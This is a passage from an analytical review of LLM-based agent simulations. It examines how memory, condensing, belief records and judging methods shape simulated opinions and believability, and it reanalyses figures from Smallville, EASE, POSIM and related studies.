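Isabella's answer could have come from memory, since the program may have put other agents' suggestions into her prompt, or from the agreeableness that Park and colleagues tentatively blamed on instruction tuning. A model trained to be helpful might answer yes to a friendly question about literature even if nobody had mentioned Shakespeare to her. The researchers report no earlier answer from her to the same question, from before the suggestions, so it isn't possible to separate the two causes in her case.

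A simple test would be to copy Isabella, delete the suggestions from one copy's memory, and ask both copies the same question. If both said yes, the remembered conversations weren't necessary for that answer. Asking whether she finds literature dull would also help, because an agent that simply tends to agree might say yes to both questions.

The two causes can also work together. If instruction tuning leads the model to make Isabella accept a suggestion out of politeness, the program stores her acceptance. A later search can then retrieve it as evidence of her interests, which would prolong the change.

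*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that helps separate the influence of what agents hear from the model's own tendencies. Ten agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, each with a persona that included an initial opinion about a claim. At each of 100 steps, the program picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet about the claim, and the other read it and wrote a reaction. A separate model then converted the reaction into a score from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The researchers instructed the agents not to use outside information. Without that instruction, invented material, such as talks with imaginary friends, appeared at a rate of about 15%.

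The 15 topics all had a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy or whether the sky is blue on a sunny day. The researchers ran each topic with a true claim and with a false one. Opinions started evenly spread, with an average of 0. When the agents' memory kept every tweet and reaction, the average ended at −1.33 for false claims and +0.52 for true ones. The agents moved towards the truth in both cases, but more strongly when the claim was false.

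In a control condition, agents with the same personas never interacted. Each gave its opinion ten times, the average number of times an agent in the network reacted to a tweet. Their opinions also tended to move towards the truth, so some of the movement in the network does not require conversation.

The agents also changed their opinions when they all started with the same one. In one test, all ten began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax. None held the opposite view, so agreeable agents should have kept agreeing with one another, but their average opinion ended at −1.3. The model's tendency to reject false claims outweighed the combined influence of the personas and the other agents' agreement. Chuang and colleagues suspect that this tendency also comes from training, possibly from the stage in which people rate a model's answers. If so, training made their agents contradict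 each other and made Isabella go along with her neighbours. The difference may be that no fact settles whether Isabella likes literature, so the model's training doesn't discourage her from politely agreeing that she does.

Conversation did have its own effect. When all ten agents began by strongly denying that global warming is real, they ended at −1.2, still mostly in denial. When two of the ten began as strong believers, the group eventually shifted towards accepting it. Only those two agents' starting opinions differed between the runs, so what the other eight heard probably caused the different outcome. This comparison covers only one topic.

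### Changing only the memories

A more direct way to study memory is to give the same agents different memories. Xiao and colleagues first ran their town through a crisis in which lead from a desalination plant got into the water, until the authorities resolved it. They then returned the town to normal and ran it twice more, once with residents who remembered the whole crisis and once with residents whose memories ended before it began. In both runs, four agents had secret instructions to spread a rumour about water pollution.

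The rumour reached 23.4% of residents who had lived through the crisis and 7.4% of those who hadn't. Residents with memories of the crisis more than doubled their visits to the desalination plant, while those without them ignored it. The personas, the town and the language model were the same in both runs, so the stored memories probably caused these differences.

It is less certain what these memories changed. The percentages measure how many agents heard the rumour, not how many believed it. The agents spreading the rumour also had memories of the crisis and drew on them. Michael, a rebellious 16-year-old, told a neighbour he was worried about the lead leak at the park, although his instructions mentioned neither lead nor a park. In the same run, but not in the other, the agents spreading the rumour urged people to protest at city hall. The rumour may have travelled further because it was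 more detailed and dramatic, not because listeners were readier to accept it.

Agents can also have similar pasts but recall them differently. For their case study on negative memories, van Duijn and colleagues put two baristas, Dolores and Maeve, in a cafe with a moody and sometimes confrontational manager, Bernard. The baristas have matching personalities. Maeve retrieves memories with the standard Smallville score, and Dolores has an extra term for emotion:

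score = recency + relevance + importance + valence

The valence term measures how strong the emotion in a memory is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies it by 1.5 if the emotion is negative. Suppose Bernard praises each barista once and criticizes her once, and the first three terms add up to 1.8 for every memory. Maeve's score uses only those three terms, so her two memories tie at 1.8. If both emotions have a strength of 0.8, Dolores's memory of the praise scores 2.6 and her memory of the criticism scores 3.0. When someone asks Dolores what Bernard is like to work for, the criticism is more likely than the praise to reach her prompt. It is also more likely to feed into a reflection about him. Dolores could therefore state a worse opinion of Bernard than Maeve does, although he treated them alike.

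The chapter describes the effect on behaviour as measurable but gives no figures, so this remains a prediction. The design is also weakened by having the two baristas work in the same room. If Dolores complains about Bernard to Maeve, the program stores the complaint in Maeve's memory too, and the difference between the two baristas shrinks. Putting each barista in her own copy of the cafe would avoid this.

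### Opinions rebuilt and opinions on record

In Smallville and in Chuang and colleagues' networks, the model generates a new answer from the agent's memory each time, and the program doesn't store the opinion separately. Only the researchers use the scores from −2 to +2. Other simulations store the opinion itself, as a number or as text, and update it after each conversation.

Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Agent-Based Modeling Framework with Multi-Round Communication*, use a number. Their 95 agents run on the model Qwen3-8B, and each has a score from −1 to +1 for its attitude to vaccination. After two agents have talked, the model writes a summary of the conversation and a new score for one of them. The program doesn't simply adopt the new score. It updates the old one with

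O_new = O_old + α Σ u · d

where d is the shift in the agent's score after talking with one neighbour, u is the strength of their relationship, and α is the agent's openness, set to 0.5 for everyone. The sum runs over all its neighbours.

Suppose an agent with a score of 0.2 talks only to a colleague, with a relationship strength of 0.4 (a value invented for this example), and afterwards rates itself at −0.3. The shift is −0.5, so its score becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.1. The agent has stated an opinion against vaccination, but its recorded score is still slightly in favour. In a design like this, a researcher has to decide which number counts as the agent's opinion.

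*POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) simulates users of the Chinese social network Weibo and keeps a longer record of each one. The record has four layers: who the user is, their psychological habits, their opinions about the current event, and six emotions with strengths from 0 to 1. Each opinion has a time, a subject and a reason. At every step, the model revises the record using the previous version, the posts the agent has just seen, and retrieved memories. Later stages work from the record and the posts, so a memory can influence what an agent writes only by changing the record.

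In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly testing the effect of keeping a record of an agent's stated opinions. EASE divides a simulation into parts so that researchers can change one at a time. They used it to rebuild EchoSim, an earlier simulation of echo chambers, and then moved its agents to a Twitter-like site where they could post, reply, repost and like. At regular intervals, the program asked each agent about its belief. In half of the conditions, the prompt reminded the agent of the opinion and belief it had last reported, while in the other half the agent had the same kinds of observations and memories but no reminder.

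Agents running on GPT-4o-mini with EchoSim's memory changed their beliefs by an average of 0.238 per step without the reminder and 0.100 with it. Removing the reminder made beliefs less stable and the population less divided in all four combinations of two models and two kinds of memory. A record therefore seems to keep an agent's beliefs closer to what it said before. This could make the agent more or less like a person, depending on how much people's answers vary, but the study has no human answers for comparison.

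The POSIM experiments also found that agents with a separate record were more stable. Zhang and colleagues reworded the input to 500 agents without changing its meaning and had a language model rate how stable each agent's decisions were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents whose program updated beliefs, motives and actions in separate steps scored 0.695, while agents on the same model that went through those stages in a single response scored 0.541.

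The researchers then removed the belief record from a simulation of a real controversy, in which 1,530 Weibo users argued about a public figure's expensive earring. The similarity between the simulated and real mix of rational, irrational and neutral posts fell from 0.790 to 0.706. The gap between simulated and real average sentiment grew from 0.029 to 0.067, and the correlation between simulated and real activity over time fell from 0.809 to 0.762.

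Memories affect the agents only through the record, so removing it cut them off from their past altogether. The result seems to be good evidence that keeping a record is better than having no access to the past, but it doesn't compare a record with an opinion rebuilt from memory. Removing the step that turns beliefs into motives did slightly more damage to the tone of the posts, with a similarity of 0.682 and a sentiment gap of 0.083. The researchers also tested the removals on only one of their three events and give no range across repeated runs.

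Editing the record gives clearer evidence that stored text affects what agents post. Zhang and colleagues saved the earring simulation at one point and restarted it from there with different psychological habits written into the record. With no edits, the proportion of negative emotion was 0.844. When every agent had a habit of looking at events rationally and from several perspectives, it fell to 0.571. A habit of empathizing with the people involved lowered it to 0.794 when 30% of the agents had it, but raised it to 0.878 when all of them did. The researchers attribute the increase to empathetic agents also absorbing other users' distress and passing it on.

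### How condensing could harden a view

Suppose Klaus hears ten remarks about Sam's campaign in a week, seven favourable and three critical. If the program keeps all ten, a question about Sam will probably bring up some of each. If it condenses them into "Klaus trusts Sam", the criticism may never reach the prompt again. The next critical remark then looks like a lone exception to an established fact about Klaus, and the model is likely to defend Sam in its answer. The program stores that answer, which adds evidence that Klaus trusts Sam the next time it condenses his memories. Mistaken reflections reinforce themselves through the same loop, but a view doesn't have to be false for this to happen.

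Condensing could also have the opposite effect. If the model wrote that Klaus has heard mixed things about Sam, he would probably answer cautiously from then on. His later answers depend on which sentence the model happens to generate.

EchoSim's agents summarize recent events in a short-term memory and then merge them into a long-term one. Sarangi and colleagues compared this with a simpler memory that has neither step. They measured polarization as the variance of the agents' beliefs, which is 0 when everyone agrees and grows as beliefs move apart. Polarization started at about 2.13 in every condition. The table shows the final polarization for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over five runs.

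| Model and prompt | Condensing memory | Simple memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reminded of its last answer | 2.990 | 2.641 |
| GPT-4o-mini, not reminded | 2.695 | 2.391 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reminded | 2.605 | 2.437 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, not reminded | 2.485 | 2.298 |

Polarization was higher with the condensing memory in every row. In the first row, it rose by 0.86 with condensing and by 0.51 without, a difference of 0.35, so condensing strengthened a division that was already forming. Without the reminder, the difference was nearly as large (0.30), which suggests that condensing and reminding have separate effects.

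Sarangi and colleagues think that condensing turns repeated exposure into a coherent story about oneself, which makes later answers more consistent and more extreme. They didn't test this explanation, and the two memories they compared differ in their whole design, not only in condensing. Their stability figures mostly don't show greater consistency. If views had hardened, agents with the condensing memory should have changed less from step to step. They did so only in the first of four comparisons, where the average change was 0.100 with condensing and 0.124 without. In the other three, they changed more, and on Qwen3.5-4B without a reminder they changed about seven times as much (0.501 against 0.070). Some of that movement may have been towards the extremes, but agents that move this much don't have hardened views. Repeatedly rewriting a summary may exaggerate the most recent material.

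What the agents read had a larger effect than how they stored it. In EchoSim's original setting, where agents see each other's opinions directly, polarization ended at 2.722 when the program showed agents views close to their own, and at 1.796, below its starting level, when it showed them opposing views.

Chuang and colleagues also compared two kinds of memory. One added each new experience to a list. The other, which they call reflective, kept a compact summary and worked each new experience into it. Unlike a Smallville reflection, the updated summary replaces the old text. They measured diversity as the standard deviation of the agents' final opinions, compared with 1.49 for the initial opinions. Some runs also included an instruction to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing views. In the strong version, agents were told to believe only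 such information and dismiss the rest.

| Claim and instruction | List of experiences | Running summary |
|---|---|---|
| False, no bias | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| False, weak bias | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| False, strong bias | 1.24 | 1.33 |
| True, no bias | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| True, weak bias | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| True, strong bias | 1.52 | 1.65 |

The agents with a running summary ended up further apart in every row, which agrees with the EASE result, but the differences are small compared with the variation between topics. The second and third figures in the last column also don't match the paper's breakdown by type of topic, which gives averages of 0.86 and 1.50. With those figures, the second row would be a tie and the gap in the third would be wider.

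Without the bias instruction, the agents in both columns still finished much closer together than they had started. The summary only slowed their convergence. It barely changed their average opinion on false claims, which was −1.37 with the summary and −1.33 with the list. The bias instruction had a much stronger effect than the memory, so it is a more reliable way to make agents stubborn. Strong bias raised diversity by 0.58 to 0.86, while the summary raised it by 0.09 to 0.28.

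### Memory in the vaccine simulation

Zhang and Jiang tested whether having a history at all makes agents resist new arguments. Agents in every version reflect on each conversation, but only some versions also keep past conversations and opinions. They ran each version ten times, with ten steps per run.

| Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Average opinion at the end | 0.389 | 0.184 |
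| Agents vaccinated | 47.1% | 32.9% |
| Opinion changes away from the other agent's view | 31.0% | 38.6% |
| Standard deviation of opinions | 0.596 | 0.594 |

Zhang and Jiang conclude that agents who remember earlier conversations respond less to new ones. In the last column, average opinion started near 0 and rose about half as far with memory as without, which fits their conclusion.

One rule in the program exaggerates the difference. At each step, an agent with an opinion above 0 has a chance of getting vaccinated, which fixes its opinion at 1. If we exclude vaccinated agents, the figures in the table imply an average opinion of about −0.16 without memory and −0.22 with it. Roughly four-fifths of the gap in average opinion therefore comes from the number of vaccinated agents, and a small early difference in who gets above 0 can grow into a large one. The rule also explains most of the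 spread in opinions. Without memory, the distance between the vaccinated agents and everyone else accounts for more than nine-tenths of the variance. The unchanged standard deviation is therefore weak evidence about whether memory divides people.

The increase in changes away from the other agent's view is more interesting, because the rule doesn't produce it directly. But the researchers count any move in the opposite direction as a reaction against the other agent, so an agent whose opinion of vaccination was falling anyway would count as repelled if it was talking to a supporter. A control without conversation, like the one Chuang and colleagues used, would have shown how often that happens, but the vaccine study didn't include one.

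### How long runs could make agents alike

Memory can also reduce the differences between agents. At the start of a run, an agent's persona is most of the text that distinguishes it from the others. As the run goes on, the prompt fills with conversations, and agents who talk to each other store many of the same ones. For example, Isabella's file comes to include her neighbours' interests, and her party appears in theirs. Xiao and colleagues warn that a character's original description carries less and less weight in long simulations, and that behaviour may become uniform. They list this as a limitation of their system but did not measure it.

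In Chuang and colleagues' simulations, diversity of opinion on false claims fell from 1.49 to 0.60, which is consistent with this account. But the runs were short, with each agent reacting to only about ten tweets, and opinions converged quickly, before much could have accumulated in memory. Agents in the control condition also moved towards the truth without hearing from anyone, so the shared model explains at least part of the similarity. Shared memories may have added to it.

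In the EASE tests, by contrast, beliefs moved apart. The selection of posts explains some of this, because agents who mostly read views like their own have little reason to change them. But polarization also rose, to 2.431, when the program showed agents a random selection, so there must be other causes. Another likely reason for the difference is that Chuang and colleagues chose topics with a correct answer, on which every agent could converge. On a question of taste or values, the model may have no such answer, although its training could still favour one side.

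The POSIM results look like further evidence of division, but they point the other way. In a simulation of a dispute about a restaurant chain's use of prepared food, what the researchers call the polarization index rose from 0.41 in the early stages to 0.67 in the late ones. They define it as

PI = 1 − H / H_max

where H is the entropy of the mix of emotions, a measure of how evenly the agents are spread across the different emotions, and H_max is its highest possible value. If every agent were angry, the index would be 1. The variance used in the EASE tests would be 0 for a population that all held the same belief. So a rise in POSIM's index means that the agents' emotions became more alike.

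The program causes some of this directly. After each step, it moves every agent's emotions towards the average of its neighbours:

e_new = (1 − ρ) · e_old + ρ · e_neighbours

With an illustrative ρ of 0.2, an agent with an anger of 0.2 whose neighbours average 0.9 rises to 0.34. Repeating this update makes connected agents' anger levels more similar even if the agents remember nothing. Real users may well get angry together too, but the rise in the index can't show that memory is responsible.

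A long-run experiment would need to follow the same agents for weeks of simulated time and measure their diversity at regular intervals. Comparing normal agents with agents whose conversations the program regularly deletes would show how much of the similarity comes from memory. A third group that never talks to anyone would show how much comes from the model.

### Comparing agents with people over time

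People also change their minds after talking to others, so a shift like Isabella's isn't a fault in itself. To find out whether it resembles human attitude change, researchers would have to question the same people several times and record what they read or heard in between. They could then build an agent from each person's first interview, give it the same material in the same order, and ask it the same questions at the same points.

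It would be most informative to compare each agent with its human counterpart and see whether the same ones changed their opinions, in the same direction and by a similar amount. Matching the overall shift isn't enough, because different individual changes can produce the same total. If support for a policy rises from 50 people in a hundred to 60, ten people may have been persuaded while nobody else moved, or 30 may have been persuaded while 20 went the other way, which is five times as many changes of mind.

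How long the changes last would also matter. Many people forget an argument within weeks, but an agent whose program has saved "Isabella is interested in literature" may repeat it indefinitely. To tell a real change from ordinary variation, the researchers would need the participants' test-retest agreement, or how often a participant gives the same answer when asked again. For the agents, they would need a copy that receives no new material, which would reveal any drift caused by the model.

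None of the experiments in this section makes that comparison. Chuang and colleagues compare their agents with the known behaviour of rule-based models, in which confirmation bias also keeps opinions apart. Sarangi and colleagues compare theirs with the simulation they rebuilt, and came close to its rise in polarization on one type of network (0.590, against 0.584 in the original). Zhang and Jiang refer to social judgment theory, a 1961 psychological theory that people accept views moderately different from their own and reject extreme ones. Their agents showed a similar pattern, often moving towards a partner who disagreed moderately and away from one who disagreed strongly. This is encouraging, but many different processes could produce the same pattern.

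Zhang and colleagues come closest, because they start each POSIM agent from a real user's earlier posts and compare the simulation with what happened on Weibo afterwards. Their comparison uses measures of the whole population, such as the mix of post types and the average sentiment. With the same data, they could check whether individual users who posted both early and late changed their position as the agents based on them did. Posts include only what people chose to say in public, though, so the researchers would still have to ask users about changes of mind they didn't post about.

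## Believability: what happens when a component is removed

Park and colleagues measured the believability of Smallville's residents by having human judges rely on their own sense of how people act. They couldn't test whether an agent changes its mind the way a particular person does, because that requires the person's answers and the residents have no human counterparts.

Believability is the right standard for a game character, because the character only has to convince the player. It also suits a setting with no correct answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, has produced superhuman players of StarCraft and Dota 2, where the program can be rewarded for winning. There was no obvious reward to train on for everyday activities such as having lunch in Hobbs Cafe.

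### The interviews

Park and colleagues ran the village with the full design for two simulated days, then interviewed the residents using 25 questions, five of each type.

| Type | Example | What a good answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | "What's your occupation?" | The persona |
| Memory | "Who is running for the election?" | Observations |
| Plans | "What will you be doing at 10pm today?" | Plans |
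| Reactions | "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?" | Common sense |
| Reflections | What would you get this person for her birthday? | Conclusions about other people |

One of the memory questions was a trick question about Kane Martinez, who isn't one of the 25 residents. Klaus's agent correctly answered that it wasn't sure who that was.

The program answered each question under four conditions. The full design could use the whole memory stream, the second version could use everything except reflections, the third everything except reflections and plans, and the fourth none of the memory stream. The researchers treat the fourth version as equivalent to the language-model agents others had built before 2023.

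The researchers hired one crowdworker for each resident to write a fifth set of answers. Each worker watched a replay of the resident's two days, looked through its memory stream and answered in its voice. The first author checked each worker's answer about a typical weekday and had four of the 25 sets redone.

The judges were 100 US adults, paid $15 an hour. Each watched a replay of one resident's life and could read everything in its memory stream. They then saw one question of each type with the answers from all five conditions, and ranked the conditions from most to least believable.

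### The ratings

The researchers turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that Xbox Live has used for its players. TrueSkill treats each ranking as the result of a five-player game and gives each player an average rating, μ, and a standard deviation, σ.

| Condition | μ | σ | How often the full design would beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 | 0.72 | – |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
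| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 | 88% |
| No reflections, plans or observations | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |

The last column isn't in the paper. It comes from TrueSkill's formula for the chance that A beats B,

P = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability and β is how much a player's performance varies from game to game. Park and colleagues don't report β, so these percentages assume TrueSkill's default of 25/6. For the full design against the version without reflections, the difference of 3.01 divided by 5.98 is 0.50, which gives 69%. Judges would therefore prefer the version without reflections about three times in ten.

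Removing reflections lowered the believability score by 3.0 points, removing plans as well lowered it by another 1.2, and removing observations lowered it by a further 4.4. The plain record of events therefore contributed more than either reflections or plans. The figure for plans is hard to interpret because the researchers removed them only from agents that had already lost their reflections. Plans might matter more, or less, to an agent that still has reflections.

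All the differences between conditions were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory.

### An effect size of 8.16

Park and colleagues summarize the gap between the full design and the version with no memory as d = 8.16, or "eight standard deviations". Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual values, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. According to the ratings, the version with no memory would win about seven comparisons in a hundred against the full design, whereas with an ordinary d of 8.16 it would win about one in 250 million.

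This version of d divides by TrueSkill's σ, which measures uncertainty about a rating rather than variation in the answers. Because σ shrinks as more rankings come in, using 400 judges instead of 100 would cut it roughly in half and double d, although the answers would be no better. A large d means that the researchers can be very confident the full design rates higher, not that it is better by that margin. The reported d also doesn't match the published ratings, since the rating difference of 8.68 divided by a pooled σ of 0.71 is about 12.2.

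The paper's significance test allows a more ordinary measure of effect size. The Kruskal–Wallis statistic for the five conditions was 150.29. If each of the 100 judges gave one complete ranking without ties, the condition accounted for about 30% of the variation in ranks (150.29 / 499). The figure would be 0% if the conditions had the same average rank and 100% if every judge gave the same order. The win rates in the table imply about 36%, so they may be slightly too high but are roughly right. The effect is solid but much smaller than 8.16 suggests.

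### Whose memories, and which people?

The questions favour agents that have the components being tested. An agent without plans can only guess what it will be doing at 10 in the evening, and five of the 25 questions call for reflection. This is a fair way to check that each component works, but it can't show how much a player would notice the absence of reflections in ordinary play. The researchers report only overall ratings, so it is also unclear whether reflections improved answers to the other 20 questions.

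All the conditions also used the same history, which the full design had produced over two simulated days. The version without reflections therefore answered questions about days in which reflections had already influenced the plans and conversations. Park and colleagues chose this deliberately, because events would have diverged in separate runs, making the conditions hard to compare. They consider the measured differences conservative, since a weaker agent would have behaved less coherently from the start.

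That is plausible, but another feature of the test makes the versions with missing components look less believable. The judges could read the whole memory stream, including reflections and plans that some versions couldn't use. When Maria's agent, without access to its reflections, doesn't know what Wolfgang would like for his birthday, a judge who has just read about his interest in mathematical music is likely to mark it down. If the agent had never generated that reflection, the same answer might look natural.

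The 2023 study never ran the village without reflection, but some later accounts say it did. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, for example, states that removing reflection made the agents' behaviour degenerate into repetitive responses within 48 simulated hours.

The crowdworkers are a weak baseline for human performance, as the researchers acknowledge. They were not trained writers, and they had to reconstruct a stranger's life from a replay and a long list of sentences, so beating them shows that a program can search a log well. Human annotators also struggled with the amount of material when Liu and colleagues compared them with GATSim's agents in 50 travel scenarios. A language-model judge preferred the agents in 23 scenarios and the humans in 20, with seven ties.

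Writing style may also have lowered the crowdworkers' scores. Taillandier and colleagues warn that evaluators overrate answers written in fluent, assertive language. Style can't easily explain the gaps between the four versions of the agent, which all used the same language model, so the ablations are more trustworthy than the comparison with people.

### Two days in the village

The second evaluation covered the whole community. Over the two days, the number of residents who knew of Sam's candidacy rose from one (4%) to eight (32%), and the number who knew of Isabella's party rose from one (4%) to thirteen (52%).

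The researchers also asked each resident whether it knew of each of the others, and counted a pair as connected if both said yes. The density of the resulting network is

η = 2|E| / (|V|(|V| − 1))

where |V| is the number of residents and |E| the number of connected pairs. It rose from 0.167 to 0.74, which is from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to about 222. Knowing of someone is a low bar for a relationship, of course.

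Isabella spent the day before the party inviting guests, gathering materials and getting help with the decorations. Five of the twelve residents who had heard about the party came. Of the seven who didn't, three cited other commitments, such as Rajiv's upcoming show, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

Other behaviour was less convincing. As the agents learned about more places, some began having lunch at the bar, which the researchers had intended for evening meetings. Some walked into an occupied dorm bathroom, apparently because the model treated it as a room for several people. A few entered shops after closing time. Park and colleagues think that many such errors would disappear if the program described places more fully, for instance by calling the bathroom a "one-person bathroom".

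These results come from a single run, with no run of a simpler design for comparison. They show that the full system can produce a party, but not which of its parts are necessary to do so.

### Running Smallville again

The party itself has replicated well. *Infected Smallville* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ran the village on GPT-4.1-mini to study how news of a disease affects social life. In three runs without such news, 13, 12 and 13 agents knew about the party, and 8, 6 and 8 attended. Five residents, including Klaus and Maria, attended every time, so the starting personas and relationships probably determine much of who comes.

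Choi and colleagues changed parts of the system they were replicating. They forced the model to answer in a fixed format, because badly formed answers had often triggered a built-in fallback such as visiting the park. They added step-by-step reasoning to nearly every call. They also replaced the yes-or-no decision to start a conversation with a score from 0 to 10 that the program converts into a probability, because the yes-or-no answer had depended too much on small changes in wording.

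The party still took place after these changes. But when the agents read about a swine flu outbreak the night before, only one or two turned up at the cafe, and in two of the three runs Isabella postponed the event.

*Affordable Generative Agents* (2024), which describes a cheaper version of the design, also reports that the news spread about as far as in the original. Getting similar numbers from two altered designs is reassuring about the result, but it is unclear how much the numbers depend on the design.

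Removing components may not change the outcome much. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) replaced each resident with two simple rules, fitted to decisions made by a DeepSeek model, for the chance of telling an acquaintance about the party and the chance of going. The simplified residents have no reflections or plans, and remember only whether they have heard the news. With about six acquaintances each, an average of 11.4 residents heard about the party and 4.5 attended, close to the original 13 and 5.

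The match depends on how many acquaintances each resident is assumed to have. With four each, which corresponds to the original starting density of 0.167, the news reached about 7 residents, which is too few. With ten, it reached about 19. No fixed number is really right, because the number of others each resident knew of grew to about 18 by the end of the original run. Even so, a word-of-mouth process with hardly any memory can produce numbers in this range, so the spread of the invitation is weak evidence for the more elaborate parts of the architecture.

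No published study seems to have repeated the 100-judge test on a current model. A repeat would be useful because a component's value can depend on the model. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, for example, the strongest reasoning models kept cooperating without reflective memory, while two others stopped completely.

### Step-level preference learning

Removing a component shows whether it matters, but not how to improve it. Gao and colleagues tried to improve all the components at once, using the choices their eight software engineers made while steering agents through social events. When an engineer picked one of three candidate outputs, the program recorded it as better than each of the other two. When an engineer wrote a new output instead, the program recorded it as better than all three. This produced 57,239 pairs of outputs, covering plans, importance ratings, reflection questions,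 reflections, actions and dialogue.

The researchers trained three small open-weight models on this data in two stages. First, supervised fine-tuning trained each model to reproduce the outputs that the engineers accepted. Direct preference optimization then used the pairs to make the accepted output more likely relative to the rejected one. In a separate test, the researchers left each model unchanged and replaced only the component that rates the importance of memories.

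The test covered ten new events, each run three times for three simulated days. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v3.2 read the full histories and scored the agents from 1 to 5 on being in the right place, acting at the right time, respecting the event's constraints, interacting well and fulfilling their role. The table averages the five scores.

| Model | Untrained | New importance ratings only | After fine-tuning | After both stages |
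|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.82 | 1.81 | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.04 | 2.12 | 2.49 | 2.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.19 | 2.16 | 2.71 | 2.80 |

GPT-5.2 averaged 2.96 without training, and agents steered by the engineers averaged 3.19. Fine-tuning therefore raised the scores of very small models most of the way to that of a much larger one, while the second stage added little.

Replacing the importance ratings barely changed the small models' scores, which is surprising because the ratings matched the engineers' choices so poorly that they looked like a major cause of forgetting. Better recall helps little if the model then plans badly or says the wrong thing.

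In one event, Isabella had to host a coffee tasting. Before training, she invited nobody, another agent spread false details, and no one came. After training, she told people about it, they passed it on, and most of them attended. Across the events, the share of time the 14B model's agents spent on coordination rose from 8% to 36%, and the share spent taking part rose from 2% to 13%. Time spent on misleading interactions fell from 8% to 2%. The agents' use of time also became much more like that of human-controlled agents.

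This did not necessarily make the agents more believable. The engineers chose outputs that were feasible and advanced the agent's goal, so the training rewards competence. A resident who forgets the coffee tasting because she is absorbed in a novel would score badly, but a player might find her entirely convincing. The scores also come from language models, two of which rated their own performances as well as those of other models.

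### When the judge is a language model

Many researchers now use language models to assess believability, because human judges are slow and expensive. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) prompts a model to score believability from 0 to 10, based on how natural the agent's behaviour is and how well it fits the character. The model has to check whether the agent confuses its identity, repeats others for no reason or is too polite for the situation. Mei would presumably lose points for excessive politeness, because she habitually thanks her husband for the conversation.

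Ablations scored this way show that removing a component can make a character less believable but more considerate. *Sentipolis* (2026) describes agents whose emotions change over time and influence what they remember and say. On Kimi-K2, believability fell by 1.22 points when emotions no longer faded, and by 1.41 when the program stopped looking up the words that best matched an emotional state. But every ablated version scored higher than the full system on empathy and on following social rules.

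*PersonaForge* (2026) tested simulated users of an AI system in 240 conversations across 40 personas and six conditions. Removing the personality traits, the human flaws or the behaviour settings had little effect on most measures (d below 0.25). Memory mattered most, particularly for whether a simulated user revealed information gradually, as people tend to. This agrees with the Smallville ratings, where observations contributed the most.

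How reliable such judges are depends a lot on what they are shown. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, simulated a family of five and checked the characters against 32 criteria written by game designers, such as how they handle conflict. A language model that read the logs agreed with human labellers only 33% of the time and caught just 12 of the 144 failures they had found. Often the log contained no relevant event to judge, such as an insult or a broken promise.

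The researchers then put the judge into the simulation as a member of the family, where it could create the situation it needed. For example, it could ask another character to fetch a coffee and watch whether the coffee arrived. Agreement with the human labels rose to 70%, but was only 33% on memory and continuity. The Smallville interviewers similarly told residents that their breakfast was burning. Gao and colleagues' judges only read histories, although the events guaranteed that there was something to coordinate.

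*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of game characters and similar agents and found no shared benchmark for believability, so these designs can't yet be ranked against each other. Only 31% of the studies used long-term memory and 38% used reflection. Response times ranged from 2.6 to 15 seconds, and a character that takes 15 seconds to return a greeting will be unconvincing however good its memory system is.

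## Accuracy: agents built from real people's accounts

The 1,052 US adults in Park and colleagues' interview study are real people, unlike Klaus, so they can answer the same questions as their agents. The researchers published the study in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They reissued it in November 2026 under a new title, with the same participants but a much stronger language model, a simpler prompt and a stricter test, and some of the original conclusions no longer held.

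### From interview to prompt

The interviewer was a program with a synthetic voice. It asked 99 scripted questions, and after each answer GPT-4o either generated a follow-up or moved on. Interviews averaged 82 follow-ups. The script is a shortened version of one that sociologists wrote for the American Voices Project, a large interview study of life in the US. Park and colleagues chose it partly because it was not designed with their tests in mind. The script begins with the participant's life story, for which it allows about ten minutes, and goes on to family, health, work, debts, politics, race and religion.

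In the 2026 version, turning a transcript into an agent takes almost no further work. For each batch of up to four survey questions, the program gives Claude Opus 5.5 a prompt containing the whole transcript, the questions with their answer options, and an instruction to answer "exactly as this person would". The model picks an option for each question. The transcript serves as the agent's memory, and the program adds nothing to it except in experiments with several steps, where it adds a note of what has happened so far.

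The researchers also built agents of the same people from other material. One gets only five demographic facts: age, gender, race, political ideology and party. Another gets a short paragraph the participant wrote about themselves, much like John Lin's persona in Smallville. A third gets the person's answers to other survey questions, and a fourth gets both those answers and the interview.

### Scoring an agent against its own person

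The main test is the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of US adults' circumstances and opinions. An answer counts as correct only if the agent chose the same option as the person.

Normalised accuracy is individual accuracy divided by test-retest agreement, the share of answers that participants repeated two weeks later. If a participant repeats 120 of 150 answers (80%) and the agent matches 105 of the 150 (70%), its normalised accuracy is 0.70 / 0.80, or 0.875.

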